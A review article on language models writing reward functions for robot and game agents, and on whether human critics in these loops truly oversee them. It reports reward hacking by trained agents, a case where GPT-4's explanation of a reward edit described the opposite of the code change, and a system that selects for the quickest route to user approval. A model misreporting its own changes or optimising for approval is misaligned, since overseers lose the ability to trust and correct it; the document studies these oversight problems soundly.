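# Human feedback in automated reward design, and whether it keeps people in charge

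## How a language model designs rewards, and where a person can step in

Automated reward design is the use of a language model to write the scoring rules by which engineers train robots and game-playing programs. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the position of some object), takes an action and receives a number. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim of training as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

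$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs the policy might produce. After training, engineers record runs of the policy, called rollouts, which people usually see as videos.

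The environment determines the possible states and actions and what each action leads to, but a designer has to supply the reward. A reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else gives an untrained robot arm little to learn from, because an arm moving at random hardly ever presses the right button. Designers therefore also reward partial progress, for instance with a term that grows as the gripper nears the button, which is called shaping. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated walking robot, whose reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for effort.

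Every term added to a reward can also be exploited. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along on its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well through behaviour the designer did not want. The same problem makes writing rewards by hand slow, because the designer often learns what a term encourages only by training on it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called the results suboptimal.

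### The reward design problem

What the designer cares about is how the trained agent behaves, and the amount of reward it collected along the way is of no interest in itself. Satinder Singh and colleagues put this distinction into formal terms in 2009. In their scheme the reward $R$ trains a policy, and a separate fitness score $F$ grades the policy that comes out. If $A$ is the training procedure, which takes a reward and returns a policy, the reward design problem is to find

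$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} F(A(R))$$

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, compares reward design methods. It gives the example of a robot that should lift a cube to a marker and hold it there for two seconds. The reward might add up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The fitness score is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give $F = 0.8$.

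The problem takes a lot of computation because evaluating even one reward means running all of $A$, which trains a policy from that reward, and then computing $F$. The formula also places no restriction on $R$, so the best reward may be a program that no expert would have written. On one set of benchmark tasks, the rewards that Ma and colleagues generated outperformed the experts' rewards while mostly correlating only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively.

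The fitness score, however, is given, and the formula has no term for what the designer intended. Sadikoglu and colleagues add one, the "behavioral gap", which they define as the average discrepancy between the policy's rollouts and the behaviour the user intended. Their search never computes this gap, because the measure of discrepancy exists only in the user's head. How far the fitness score can differ from the user's intention depends on the task. In Eureka's tests, the instruction for one simulated humanoid is to run as fast as possible, and $F$ is the distance it gains, with no term for how it runs. The instructions can also be wrong. In the same set of tasks, the description of DoorCloseInward calls for opening a closed door.

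### The loop without a person

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built at NVIDIA and three American universities, was an early system that used a language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, for the whole search for a reward function. Much of the later work follows the same loop.

A run starts from a prompt that contains the source code of the simulated environment and a short description of the task. A script first cuts the code down to the parts that expose the state and action variables, leaving out any reward that came with the environment. The rest of the prompt is generic advice, for example that the reward may use only variables the environment defines and must return each of its components along with the total.

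The model independently generates 16 candidate reward functions from this one prompt. Sampling many candidates guards against bugs, since the chance that all of them crash falls exponentially with their number. In every environment the team tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka then trains a policy on each working candidate, using graphics processors that simulate many robots in parallel. It computes each policy's fitness score and keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest.

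Ma and colleagues call the next step reward reflection. A program writes out, as text, the values that each component of the winning reward took at intervals during training, along with the fitness score at the same moments. The text also gives the model rules of thumb for reading these figures. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it, and if one component is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it. The winning code and this summary go back to the model with a request for a better reward, and the model writes 16 new candidates. When the team cut the summary down to the fitness score alone, the average normalised score across one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

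One run consists of five such rounds, or 80 candidates. Because a search can get stuck on a mediocre reward, Eureka makes five independent runs for each task, producing 400 reward functions in total. The procedure does not require a person to read any of them or watch any of the policies. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The language model used is now several generations old, and the experts' rewards were those shipped with the benchmarks.

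The *Bird's-Eye View* comparison, known as BIRD, records one real round of this loop. The task, from a set of simulated robot-arm exercises called Meta-World, is to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards from one prompt, labelled A to H, and all eight passed the check for errors. Each then trained a policy for a million simulated steps. The policy from reward A pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the policy from H in none. Eureka's rule kept A and discarded the other seven. The model then received figures on how A's components, including terms for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training, and revised A into a new version, A′. Later rounds tend to bring smaller changes. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and BIRD suggests that revision probably mainly tunes the weights.

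Selection in that round relied on a success rate, which cannot distinguish one way of pressing a button from another. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. They told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package, which counts as success if only its landing place matters. In their own loop, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, scores the rollouts against each part of the instruction and explains the failures. These judgments replace the fitness score. ROOT also uses a video model to assess the rollouts, and people enter only afterwards, to compare finished policies. These systems add automated visual assessment to the loop Eureka used in 2023, but the loop still runs from start to finish without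 a person.

### The places where a person can enter

People shape every loop before it starts by choosing the task description and the fitness score. Once the loop is running, they can step in at several more points, which differ in how much they let a person change.

A person can write the first reward. Eureka needs no modification for this, because the human reward replaces the first round's output and the model then improves on it. This adds the person's knowledge of what matters in the task early, but later rounds can overwrite it.

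A person can also edit the code. Generated rewards are short programs that an engineer can read, and changing a weight or deleting a term takes seconds. This resembles the older practice of letting users add their own reward to the one that comes with the environment, which *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the most common form of reward shaping. Editing well is harder than it looks, though, because a term's name can be misleading. One example reward that Ma and colleagues print, for a robot hand that turns an object, subtracts a term named "angular velocity penalty". The penalty starts once the spin passes a threshold, is largest just beyond it and then shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster, although anyone going by the name would expect it to grow.

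The most natural way for a non-programmer to step in is to watch a rollout and write a critique. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process in Text2Reward, a system from the same period as Eureka. Users without expertise in reinforcement learning can describe what is wrong with the trained policy, and the language model then revises the reward. Eureka has an optional mode of the same kind.

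A person can instead rank rollouts. REvolve, a method for tasks such as driving where good behaviour is hard to put into numbers, shows people pairs of videos and turns their preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings serve as the fitness score, which gives people strong influence because the score decides which candidates are kept and used to produce the next ones. However, a person must judge every pair.

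Finally, a person can accept a result, send it back or end the search. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) describes a system for managing electricity grids that gives an expert a narrow version of this role. A language model's assessments feed into the reward during training, and the expert inspects and corrects them only when their reliability comes into question. This saves the expert's time, but the expert's usefulness depends on what triggers a review, because errors that raise no doubt go into the reward unchecked.

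*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that trains agents for a racing video game without a fitness score. A vision-language model compares the trained agents in pairs, a statistical ranking picks the winner, and a person comments on that one agent. The paper limits the person's part because human effort "scales unfavorably with the number of reward functions generated". In the algorithm as printed, the comment goes into the prompt for the next round, and the comment after the final round goes into a prompt that is never sent to a model. No line allows the person to reject the winner, look at the losers or end the search. The model's preferences accumulate across rounds, and later rounds train only the candidates that agree best with them. A researcher could still interrupt the program or work around these limits, but the algorithm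 itself lets the person only advise, while the model's judgments decide which agents are selected.

The person is also easy to remove again. BIRD includes a version of REvolve that replaces the human rankings with a benchmark score, and a version of the Gran Turismo loop that replaces the human critic with a language model. Both substitutions come from the original papers. Of the 12 methods in BIRD that learn from training results, the comparison lists a human evaluator for only one, the interactive version of Text2Reward.

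### What being in charge requires

Researchers on human oversight have studied similar situations for longer, mostly involving weapons and decisions about people. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and propose that it is effective if and only if the person has four things. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would help. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or very bored person may lack. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

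Their notion of a "pseudo-option" is useful for reward design. Examples include a stop button that does not work and any setting where the system ignores the person's actions by default. The comment after the final Gran Turismo round is close to one. Having no real choice may also reduce people's sense of involvement. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. That finding concerns how people felt, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would oversee a system.

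In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on the debate about autonomous weapons to argue that being "in the loop" does not amount to control. A person can be present, and even able to influence part of a process, while lacking the information or options that matter. They set two conditions for meaningful control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently had these been different. "Tracing" requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system.

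On this account, the reasons a system tracks can be those of a designer who is long gone, rather than the operator's. A fully automatic loop could therefore be under meaningful human control even without a reviewer, provided its fitness score reflected the reasons of whoever wrote it. That may well be true for a task like balancing a pole on a cart, where the fitness score is how long the pole stays up. It isn't true of the thrown package, because people had a reason to want a gentle push and the score checks only where the package lands. Having a person review rollouts is one way to bring the missing reasons back in, but whether it works depends on what the person can see and do.

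By these accounts, a person in a reward design loop needs three things. They need access to what matters, which may mean a video, the reward code, measurements such as contact force, or the candidates the loop discarded. They need the power to change the outcome or refuse it. They also need the time and skill to judge, and the literature is pessimistic about this. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual difficulties of an operator in an automated chain as limited information, short decision times and a tendency to accept passively whatever the system proposes. Sterz and colleagues add that automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, becomes more likely the better the machine usually performs. Good intentions also matter, but in published reward design experiments they are hard to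 separate from an interest in the method's success. In the Gran Turismo work, for example, all the human feedback came from a member of the research team.

### Steering, oversight and rubber-stamping

A person who takes part in a loop may steer it, oversee it, or rubber-stamp its results. Steering means giving input that changes what the loop produces. Oversight means being able to notice an unwanted result, understand it well enough to judge it, and reject or correct it. Rubber-stamping means approving no matter what one is shown.

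Suppose a person watches the policy from reward A press its button and comments that the arm should approach more slowly. The model adds a speed penalty, and the next policy approaches more slowly. The person has steered the search, because the result would have been different without the comment. But suppose the new policy also presses far too hard, and the video doesn't show it. Pleased with the slower approach, the person approves the policy, and would have done so even if the force had been twice as great. Another person might write no comments, look only at the final policy and its force readings, and reject it. That person has overseen the result without steering the search.

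Steering cannot replace oversight because it only requires that a person's input change the result. Oversight also requires that the person's judgment depend on the result, and that their refusal or correction take effect. All of this happened in a small episode during the development of BIRD. A model judge was scoring video clips whose camera angles hid the outcome it was supposed to assess. People who inspected the clips noticed this, understood why the scores could not be trusted, and had the clips rendered again.

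The difference also determines which experiments count as evidence. To demonstrate steering, researchers can run a loop with and without human comments and compare the policies. Eureka's human-feedback mode is a demonstration of this kind, in which a person's comments produced a running gait that most viewers preferred. It doesn't show whether the person would have caught a bad gait that looked good. Approval records are also weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves twenty policies in twenty rounds may have carefully checked twenty good policies or may approve anything. To find out which, researchers have to include a policy with a known fault and see whether the reviewer still approves it.

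## Demonstrations of people critiquing rollouts and editing generated rewards

Most published demonstrations with people in the loop date from 2023 and 2024, and the language models that wrote the rewards are now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. The demonstrations are still useful because several teams published both the comments and the reward code, which lets readers see what a person asked for and what the model then changed.

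### Comments on a video

In Text2Reward, a 2023 version of GPT-4 receives a goal in plain language, a compact Python description of the robot and the objects around it, and a list of helper functions. It can also receive the verified reward for the most similar task in a library as a worked example. GPT-4 writes a reward, and the system trains a policy on it. The user then sees a video of the policy and its learning curve, which plots success against training time, but never the code. The user's comments on the video go into the next prompt, GPT-4 revises the reward, and training starts again.

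Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed the feedback process in *Text2Reward* for people who cannot program, but in their experiments they wrote the comments themselves, using only what such a user would see.

Their main test was Stack Cube, in which a robot arm has to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another cube and let go so that it stays still. Rewards from a single prompt did not solve this reliably. The team sampled six rewards written by GPT-4, three with a worked example in the prompt and three without, and gave two rounds of feedback. Feedback raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent for rewards written with the example, and by less for the others.

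A likely reason is the structure of the code. On two similar cube tasks, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 used the example to separate the stages of the task (approach, grasp, lift) with conditional statements, whereas without an example it added up the terms for every stage. Someone watching a video can see that the arm never releases the cube, but not that the reward has no separate stage for releasing it, so their comment may only add one more term to a badly organised sum. The team suggests having the model settle the stages first and work out the detailed terms with the user afterwards. Their comparison also has no run in which GPT-4 tried again without a comment, so we can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of two more attempts.

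The other example shows more clearly what a comment can add. The team told a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to lie down, and it did, but not the way up the user wanted. The user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy produced that posture. Both postures fit the instruction, so a fitness score based on the instruction alone could not have distinguished between the policies. In a separate evaluation without feedback, the researchers watched 100 Ant rollouts and counted 98 as successfully lying down.

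Comments of this kind are slow to take effect. Training one policy took between half an hour and ten hours on the benchmark that includes Stack Cube, so a user might not see the result of a comment until the next day.

### Four comments on a running robot

Eureka's human-feedback mode gives the person's words more weight. GPT-4 writes one candidate reward per round instead of 16, so there is no selection, and a written comment replaces the automatic summary of training. The mode does not use the fitness score. Ma and colleagues used it to teach a simulated humanoid to run, and they published every comment and reward.

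GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized effort, joints at their limits and falling. In the first comment, a person called the humanoid's learned movement a "forward squat jump" and asked for running instead. GPT-4 then added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground.

The robot now alternated its legs but kept its torso very low. The second comment called this a "duck walk" and asked for upright running. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height. The next policy hopped along on one foot, and the third comment again asked for upright running. GPT-4 added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but deleted the low-torso penalty and the height reward.

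In the fourth comment, the person pointed out that the low-torso penalty was gone and asked for it back. GPT-4 restored it in the fifth and last reward. The height reward, which the comment had not mentioned, was still missing.

The first three comments critique a rollout, but the fourth depends on comparing two versions of the code. Although Ma and colleagues kept the wording colloquial so that the feedback would not require expertise, a person with only the video could not have written the last comment and would have had to wait to see whether the duck walk came back. GPT-4 apparently still had the earlier exchange in its prompt, since its reply mentions the duck walk, yet it had dropped the remedy, so the person had to keep track of what earlier comments had achieved.

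The team then asked 20 students to compare two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with the comments and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward from the automatic search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments, although it ran slightly slower. That version took five training runs, while the automatic search went through as many as 400 candidates.

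This is good evidence that a few sentences of feedback can supply something the fitness score lacks, since that score measured only the humanoid's forward speed. It is weaker evidence that the new gait is safer, as the team describes it, because the students reported which video they preferred and nobody measured falls, joint loads or how the robot responded to a push.

### Corrections in a live conversation

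Some systems avoid the long wait between comments by planning actions instead of training a policy. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to set the parameters of a reward, which they passed to a planner. The planner simulates a short stretch of the future, picks the actions that score best, carries out the first of them and plans again. The user sees the robot move almost immediately and can correct it in words.

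The speed comes at the price of a restricted reward, which always has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, and the function $n_i$ turns that gap into a nonnegative penalty, weighted by $w_i$. For the height $h$ of the robot's body, the gap is $h - \psi$. When a user asks a robot dog to lift its paw even higher, GPT-4 only has to raise a target.

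On 17 tasks for a robot dog and a robot hand, this approach solved 90%, against 50% for a baseline that could only combine ready-made skills. The evidence on corrections is much thinner, with only two showcase sessions. In one, four instructions taught the robot dog to moonwalk. After it stood up on its hind legs, the user told it that the front paws didn't need to stay at a certain height and that it should leave them to the controller. The user then asked for a moonwalk, and finally had to explain that this means walking backward while the feet swing as if moving forward, and to set a speed. The remark about the paws suggests that the user knew the reward contained a target for their height, which someone watching the robot would have had to guess. In the other session, the four instructions were steps in a plan to open a drawer, put an apple in it, let go and close the drawer, and none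 of them corrected a mistake.

A user of this system can ask only for what its fixed set of terms can express. Yu and colleagues note that it does not support rewards that change over time, and that a request such as "walk gracefully" is hard to specify in words. The planner also produced movements too fast for real robot arms, so the engineers wrote an extra term that favours slow, steady motion. A user's comment could not have added that term, because GPT-4 could only call functions already on the list.

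Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) measured corrections on a much larger scale in the successor to this work, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*. They recruited 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers to teach five kinds of simulated robot a total of 78 tasks. The participants typed into a chat window beside the simulation and were told to comment on the robot's behaviour, not its code. Each session allowed at most seven rounds of feedback. A typical exchange took 56 seconds, most of which the user spent watching the robot.

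The users rated each response good or bad, depending on whether the robot had done what they had just asked, and at the end they marked the session a success or a failure. The team compared four versions of the system without telling users which one they were using. One was unmodified PaLM 2, a Google language model. Another added similar past sessions to the prompt. The other two were PaLM 2 models trained further on successful sessions, one to predict the final code directly and the other to predict the whole conversation. The table gives results on 27 tasks that the team left out of this training.

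| Version | Sessions that succeeded | Succeeded on the first instruction | Succeeded after corrections | Responses to corrections rated good | Turns per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 unchanged | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 2.4 |
| With past sessions in the prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 2.0 |
| Trained to jump to the final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 1.6 |
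| Trained to predict the conversation | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 26.5% | 1.9 |

With the unchanged model, corrections raised the share of successful sessions from 17.5% to 39.4%. This is the best evidence among these demonstrations that people without technical training can steer generated rewards. Even in the best version, however, users rated only about a quarter of the responses to their corrections as good. Difficult sessions pull this figure down because they contribute the most responses, but a typical correction still failed to produce the behaviour the user wanted.

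The average number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9. Liang and colleagues give the figures as 2.4 and 1.9, but those count turns, including the opening instruction. These averages cover only successful sessions, and failed ones typically ran for five or six turns. In a smaller test of eight tasks on real robots, average success rose from 53.8% to 75%, with no change in the number of turns.

The team trained the version that predicts conversations on 299 successful sessions, plus reworded copies, to continue a conversation to its end, including the user's future comments. In live use, it generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and sends the first response from it. This matters for oversight because the system is selecting for the quickest route to the user's approval.

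That approval depended on whether the user believed the robot had completed the task. The only independent check on the users' judgment was a filter that removed less than 4% of the data as invalid or incorrect. If a user had accepted a behaviour that looked finished but wasn't, the session would have entered the training data as a success. This may not have happened often, since many of the tasks, such as opening a drawer halfway, are easy to check by eye.

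Users also differed in how well they taught. The team chose ten of the 35 as top users, based on their success rate and the difficulty of their tasks, and had the model respond to everyone as if they were top users. Without this step, the best version's success rate on the held-back tasks the team checked fell by 10.5 percentage points. Users as a whole did not improve noticeably with practice, so the gains probably came from better models.

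### Changing the reward itself

In Eureka's human-initialisation mode, a person supplies the first round's reward instead of a comment. The human-written rewards in the experiment came with the benchmark, so the people who wrote them took no part in the loop.

Ma and colleagues tried this on several tasks for a pair of robot hands, choosing tasks on which the human rewards varied in how well they did against Eureka's own. The combination beat both the human reward and the fully automatic search on every task. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, the human reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and the best revision after one round reached 91%.

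The printed code shows the problem with the human reward, which gave credit for bringing the kettle's spout to the bucket only when the summed distance from each hand's fingers to their handle was below 0.7. During training, the left hand's sum averaged 0.88, so the policy seldom earned the credit. GPT-4 kept the measurements and the condition, but reshaped the distance terms and gave the spout term the largest weight. This fits the team's interpretation that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at balancing them.

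The revision for another task, in which one hand throws an object and the other catches it, raised success from 33% to 64%. GPT-4 explained that the rotation term had barely changed during training. It would therefore make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. With $d$ for the object's distance from its target and $r$ for its rotation error, the code changed as follows:

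$$e^{-10d - 0.2r} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-12.5d - 0.1r}$$

The new reward is half as sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance, while the explanation described the opposite for both. The revision worked, but a reviewer who read only the explanation would have approved a change that GPT-4 had not made.

In this mode, the person acts only once, at the start. By contrast, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, built a system that lets people step in repeatedly, and recorded when they did and what they changed. The system generates reward machines, which resemble flowcharts. Each box is a stage of the task, such as looking for a key or heading for a door. Specified events move the agent between stages, and each move can carry a reward. A short program, the labelling function, checks at every step whether one of these events has occurred. One language model drafts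 the machine, the labelling function and a plain-language instruction for each stage, and a second model criticises the draft over several rounds. A person can take the second model's place in any round.

People stepped in on three of the seven groups of tasks in the record. In a game where the agent has to unlock a door with a key, the first machine did not account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. A person pointed this out, the model added the missing transition, and the agent solved the task. In a harder game with several rooms, the machine gave too few rewards to learn from. A person suggested adding intermediate rewards for signs of progress, such as crossing doors or entering new rooms. On robot-arm tasks, the reward values led the arm to stop at partial success, such as grasping an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the values directly and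 left the events as they were.

In the key example, picking up the key earns 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so an agent that keeps picking it up and dropping it gains nothing. Creus Castanver and colleagues give a proof sketch that the machine's rewards do not change which policy is best for the original task, provided that no loop of stages has a positive total and the final reward exceeds everything the agent could collect without finishing. A person can check the first condition by adding up the rewards around each loop, without training anything. A long formula of weighted terms rarely allows such a simple check.

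The other four groups needed no intervention, but their correctness was checked in different ways. For a simple key-and-door game, a person confirmed that the machine was correct after three rounds between the two models. For a large set of small puzzle worlds, the team generated machines for 1,000 tasks without human intervention. A judge model from the Qwen3 family scored their correctness, and one of the strongest generators it scored came from the same family. The main multi-task experiment trained agents on at most ten of these tasks at once, so agents' behaviour could not have revealed errors the judge missed in the remaining machines.

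The paper concludes that human verifiers are "not strictly required", although they can improve the output. The interventions it lists support this for getting agents to learn. They all fixed machines that were incomplete or held back learning, and none stopped a machine that successfully trained an agent towards the wrong goal.

### Faults that drew no comment

A few comments can clearly redirect a short loop, but none of these teams tested whether the same people would have rejected a bad reward. In most cases, the problem was obvious from the outcome. The cube wasn't on the other cube, the humanoid was hopping, or the arm held an object and didn't move. A person who catches these failures may still miss a reward that produces a good-looking video for the wrong reasons.

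Eureka's running experiment allows a partial check, because Ma and colleagues also print the code that defines what the humanoid can sense. From the second round on, every reward contained a term that a code comment described as a penalty for jumping, with both feet off the ground. The term uses two entries in the robot's list of measurements, but the sensing code shows that these hold forces at two joints and that the foot sensor readings come later in the list. The term also sums its result over all the simulated robots and subtracts that total from each one's reward, so a robot that jumped would have lost no more than one that kept its feet on the ground.

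The reward for alternating the legs has a similar weakness. It rewards the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn it by holding one joint bent and the other straight without taking a step.

These errors may have done little damage, since most viewers liked the final gait. But although the person who wrote the fourth comment read the code closely enough to notice a missing penalty, none of the four comments mentions the jumping penalty, which stayed in the reward to the end and never measured jumping.

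## Comparisons of the same loop with and without a person

Researchers can measure what a person adds to a reward design loop by running it with and without the person and comparing the resulting policies. The early demonstrations rarely allowed this. In Eureka's running experiment, for example, the runs with and without a person also differed widely in how many rewards they tried. Three later projects come closer to a matched comparison: the racing agents at Sony AI, REvolve, and a 2026 method called ICPL. The runs without a person vary in what they use instead (a language model's summary, a formula, or no feedback at all), which limits what each comparison can show.

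### Comments on each round's winner

In each round of the Gran Turismo loop, a language model writes ten rewards, a filter selects five for training, and a person comments on the agent that the model judge picks. Ma and colleagues at Sony AI ran four rounds with a deliberately vague instruction, asking for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. After the last round, they trained an agent from scratch on the winning reward for five times as long.

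Sportsmanship has no direct measure, so the team used as stand-ins the time a car spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the legal track. They needed the off-track measure because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, a form of reward hacking. The team based the limits on GT Sophy, Sony's existing champion-level agent. Experts had refined Sophy's reward by hand. The team trained Sophy five times and took the worst value of each measure as the limit. Any agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

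They then compared three versions of the loop, with ten runs of each.

| Version | Agents trained per round | Who comments | Final agents within both limits | Final agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single candidate | 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Closed loop | 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model judge worked the same way in the full and the closed loop, so the difference between them comes from the comments. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as wide as 10 to 3 would turn up by chance in about 3 of every 1,000 repetitions if the source of the comments made no difference. A gap of 10 to 8 would turn up by chance almost half the time. The person's comments therefore clearly mattered for keeping the rules, but the evidence that extra candidates helped is weak.

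The closed loop's best agent was fast, staying on average about as close to the leading car as Sophy did. Ma and colleagues think the loop's average result was poor mainly because so many of its agents broke the limits. After tracking the agents from round to round, they also write that rewards "tend to diverge in performance without human grounding".

However, the two loops differed in more than who wrote the comments. The team prompted the language model to summarise the agent's driving objectively and not to judge whether any behaviour was good or bad, whereas the person was free to criticise. The model's summary also covered at most the first three minutes of a race that could last half an hour, and a person who kept watching would have seen more. The result therefore shows that a person's critique works better than a neutral description, but a model told to look for rule-breaking might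 have closed some of the gap. The team used GPT-4o to write the rewards and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and much stronger models now exist for both.

The author who gave all the feedback knew the project and presumably what the team would measure, so an ordinary player's comments might have helped less. The comment after the last round goes unused, so only three comments shaped each run, or about thirty across the ten runs of the full loop. The prompt gave these comments a lot of weight by calling them "ground truth" feedback, a label it did not give to the training figures.

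The team also asked the loop for two unusual behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People judged one run of each behaviour to be good enough. There was no closed-loop run for comparison, so these results show what the system can do but not what the person added.

### Votes that decide which rewards survive

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) gives people more power by using their votes as the fitness score. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and each one trains a policy. Evaluators then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips and choose the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes to mark which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which needed improvement. A template turns the ticks into sentences, which GPT-4 receives whenever it later revises that reward.

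Every policy starts with an Elo rating of 1500. Before each comparison, the system calculates the score it expects policy A to get against policy B from their ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and afterwards it adjusts A's rating by how far the result differed:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if it ties. If two policies rated 1500 are compared and one wins, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. A policy rated 1500 that beats one rated 1700 gains about 24 points, because it was expected to lose.

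In REvolve, GPT-4 makes each new reward by changing one component of an existing reward or combining the best components of two, and highly rated rewards are more likely to be the starting point. REvolve divides its rewards into 13 groups, and a new reward joins its group only if its rating is at least the group's average. REvolve can therefore keep a promising reward with one serious flaw, which Eureka would discard, and repair it later.

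A search ran for seven generations, or 112 rewards. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 judgments. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds.

The team ran both REvolve and Eureka with and without people. In the automatic versions, a hand-written formula supplies the fitness score, and training statistics replace the evaluators' comments. The formula differs across the three simulated tasks. For driving, it penalises collisions and rewards keeping to the right speed and close to the planned path. For a humanoid, the score is the average forward speed, or zero if the robot falls. For a robot hand opening a door, the score is higher the sooner the door opens.

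On all three tasks, both methods scored higher on these formulas with people than without them. REvolve with people scored highest, apart from an expert human driver in the driving task. This is surprising because the automatic versions selected rewards using the same formulas that the team used for grading, while the evaluators never applied them. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the formulas for the humanoid and the hand gave GPT-4 too little to work with, and that people's comments were more detailed. The prompts they print for the driving task support this, because GPT-4 received training statistics as well as comments in the version with people, and so had strictly more information when people took part. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the votes from that of the ticked boxes, because the automatic versions dropped both.

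The team then had a new group of evaluators, who had taken no part in the searches, compare the best policies from each method.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

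The version with people was rated higher in all six pairings. Using new evaluators rules out the possibility that people simply liked the policies they had shaped. The gaps are moderate, though. REvolve with people leads REvolve Auto by 46 to 72 points, which by the Elo formula means viewers would prefer it about 57% to 60% of the time. For Eureka, the range is 61% to 67%. A single vote between two equally rated policies opens a 32-point gap, so the smaller differences may not be stable.

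The table also shows that the loop can be improved without adding people. REvolve Auto practically matches Eureka with people on door opening and does better on driving. On these tasks, a better search procedure helped at least as much as adding ten evaluators to a weaker one.

### The best and worst of six videos

In-context preference learning (ICPL) takes much less human effort. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six working rewards, and a person watches a video of each result and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives those two rewards, with figures on how their components behaved in training and an account of how each round's favourite differed from the one before. At the end, the person picks the best of the five favourites. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts 49 comparisons in total, with nine in each round to find the best and worst videos and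 four for the final choice.

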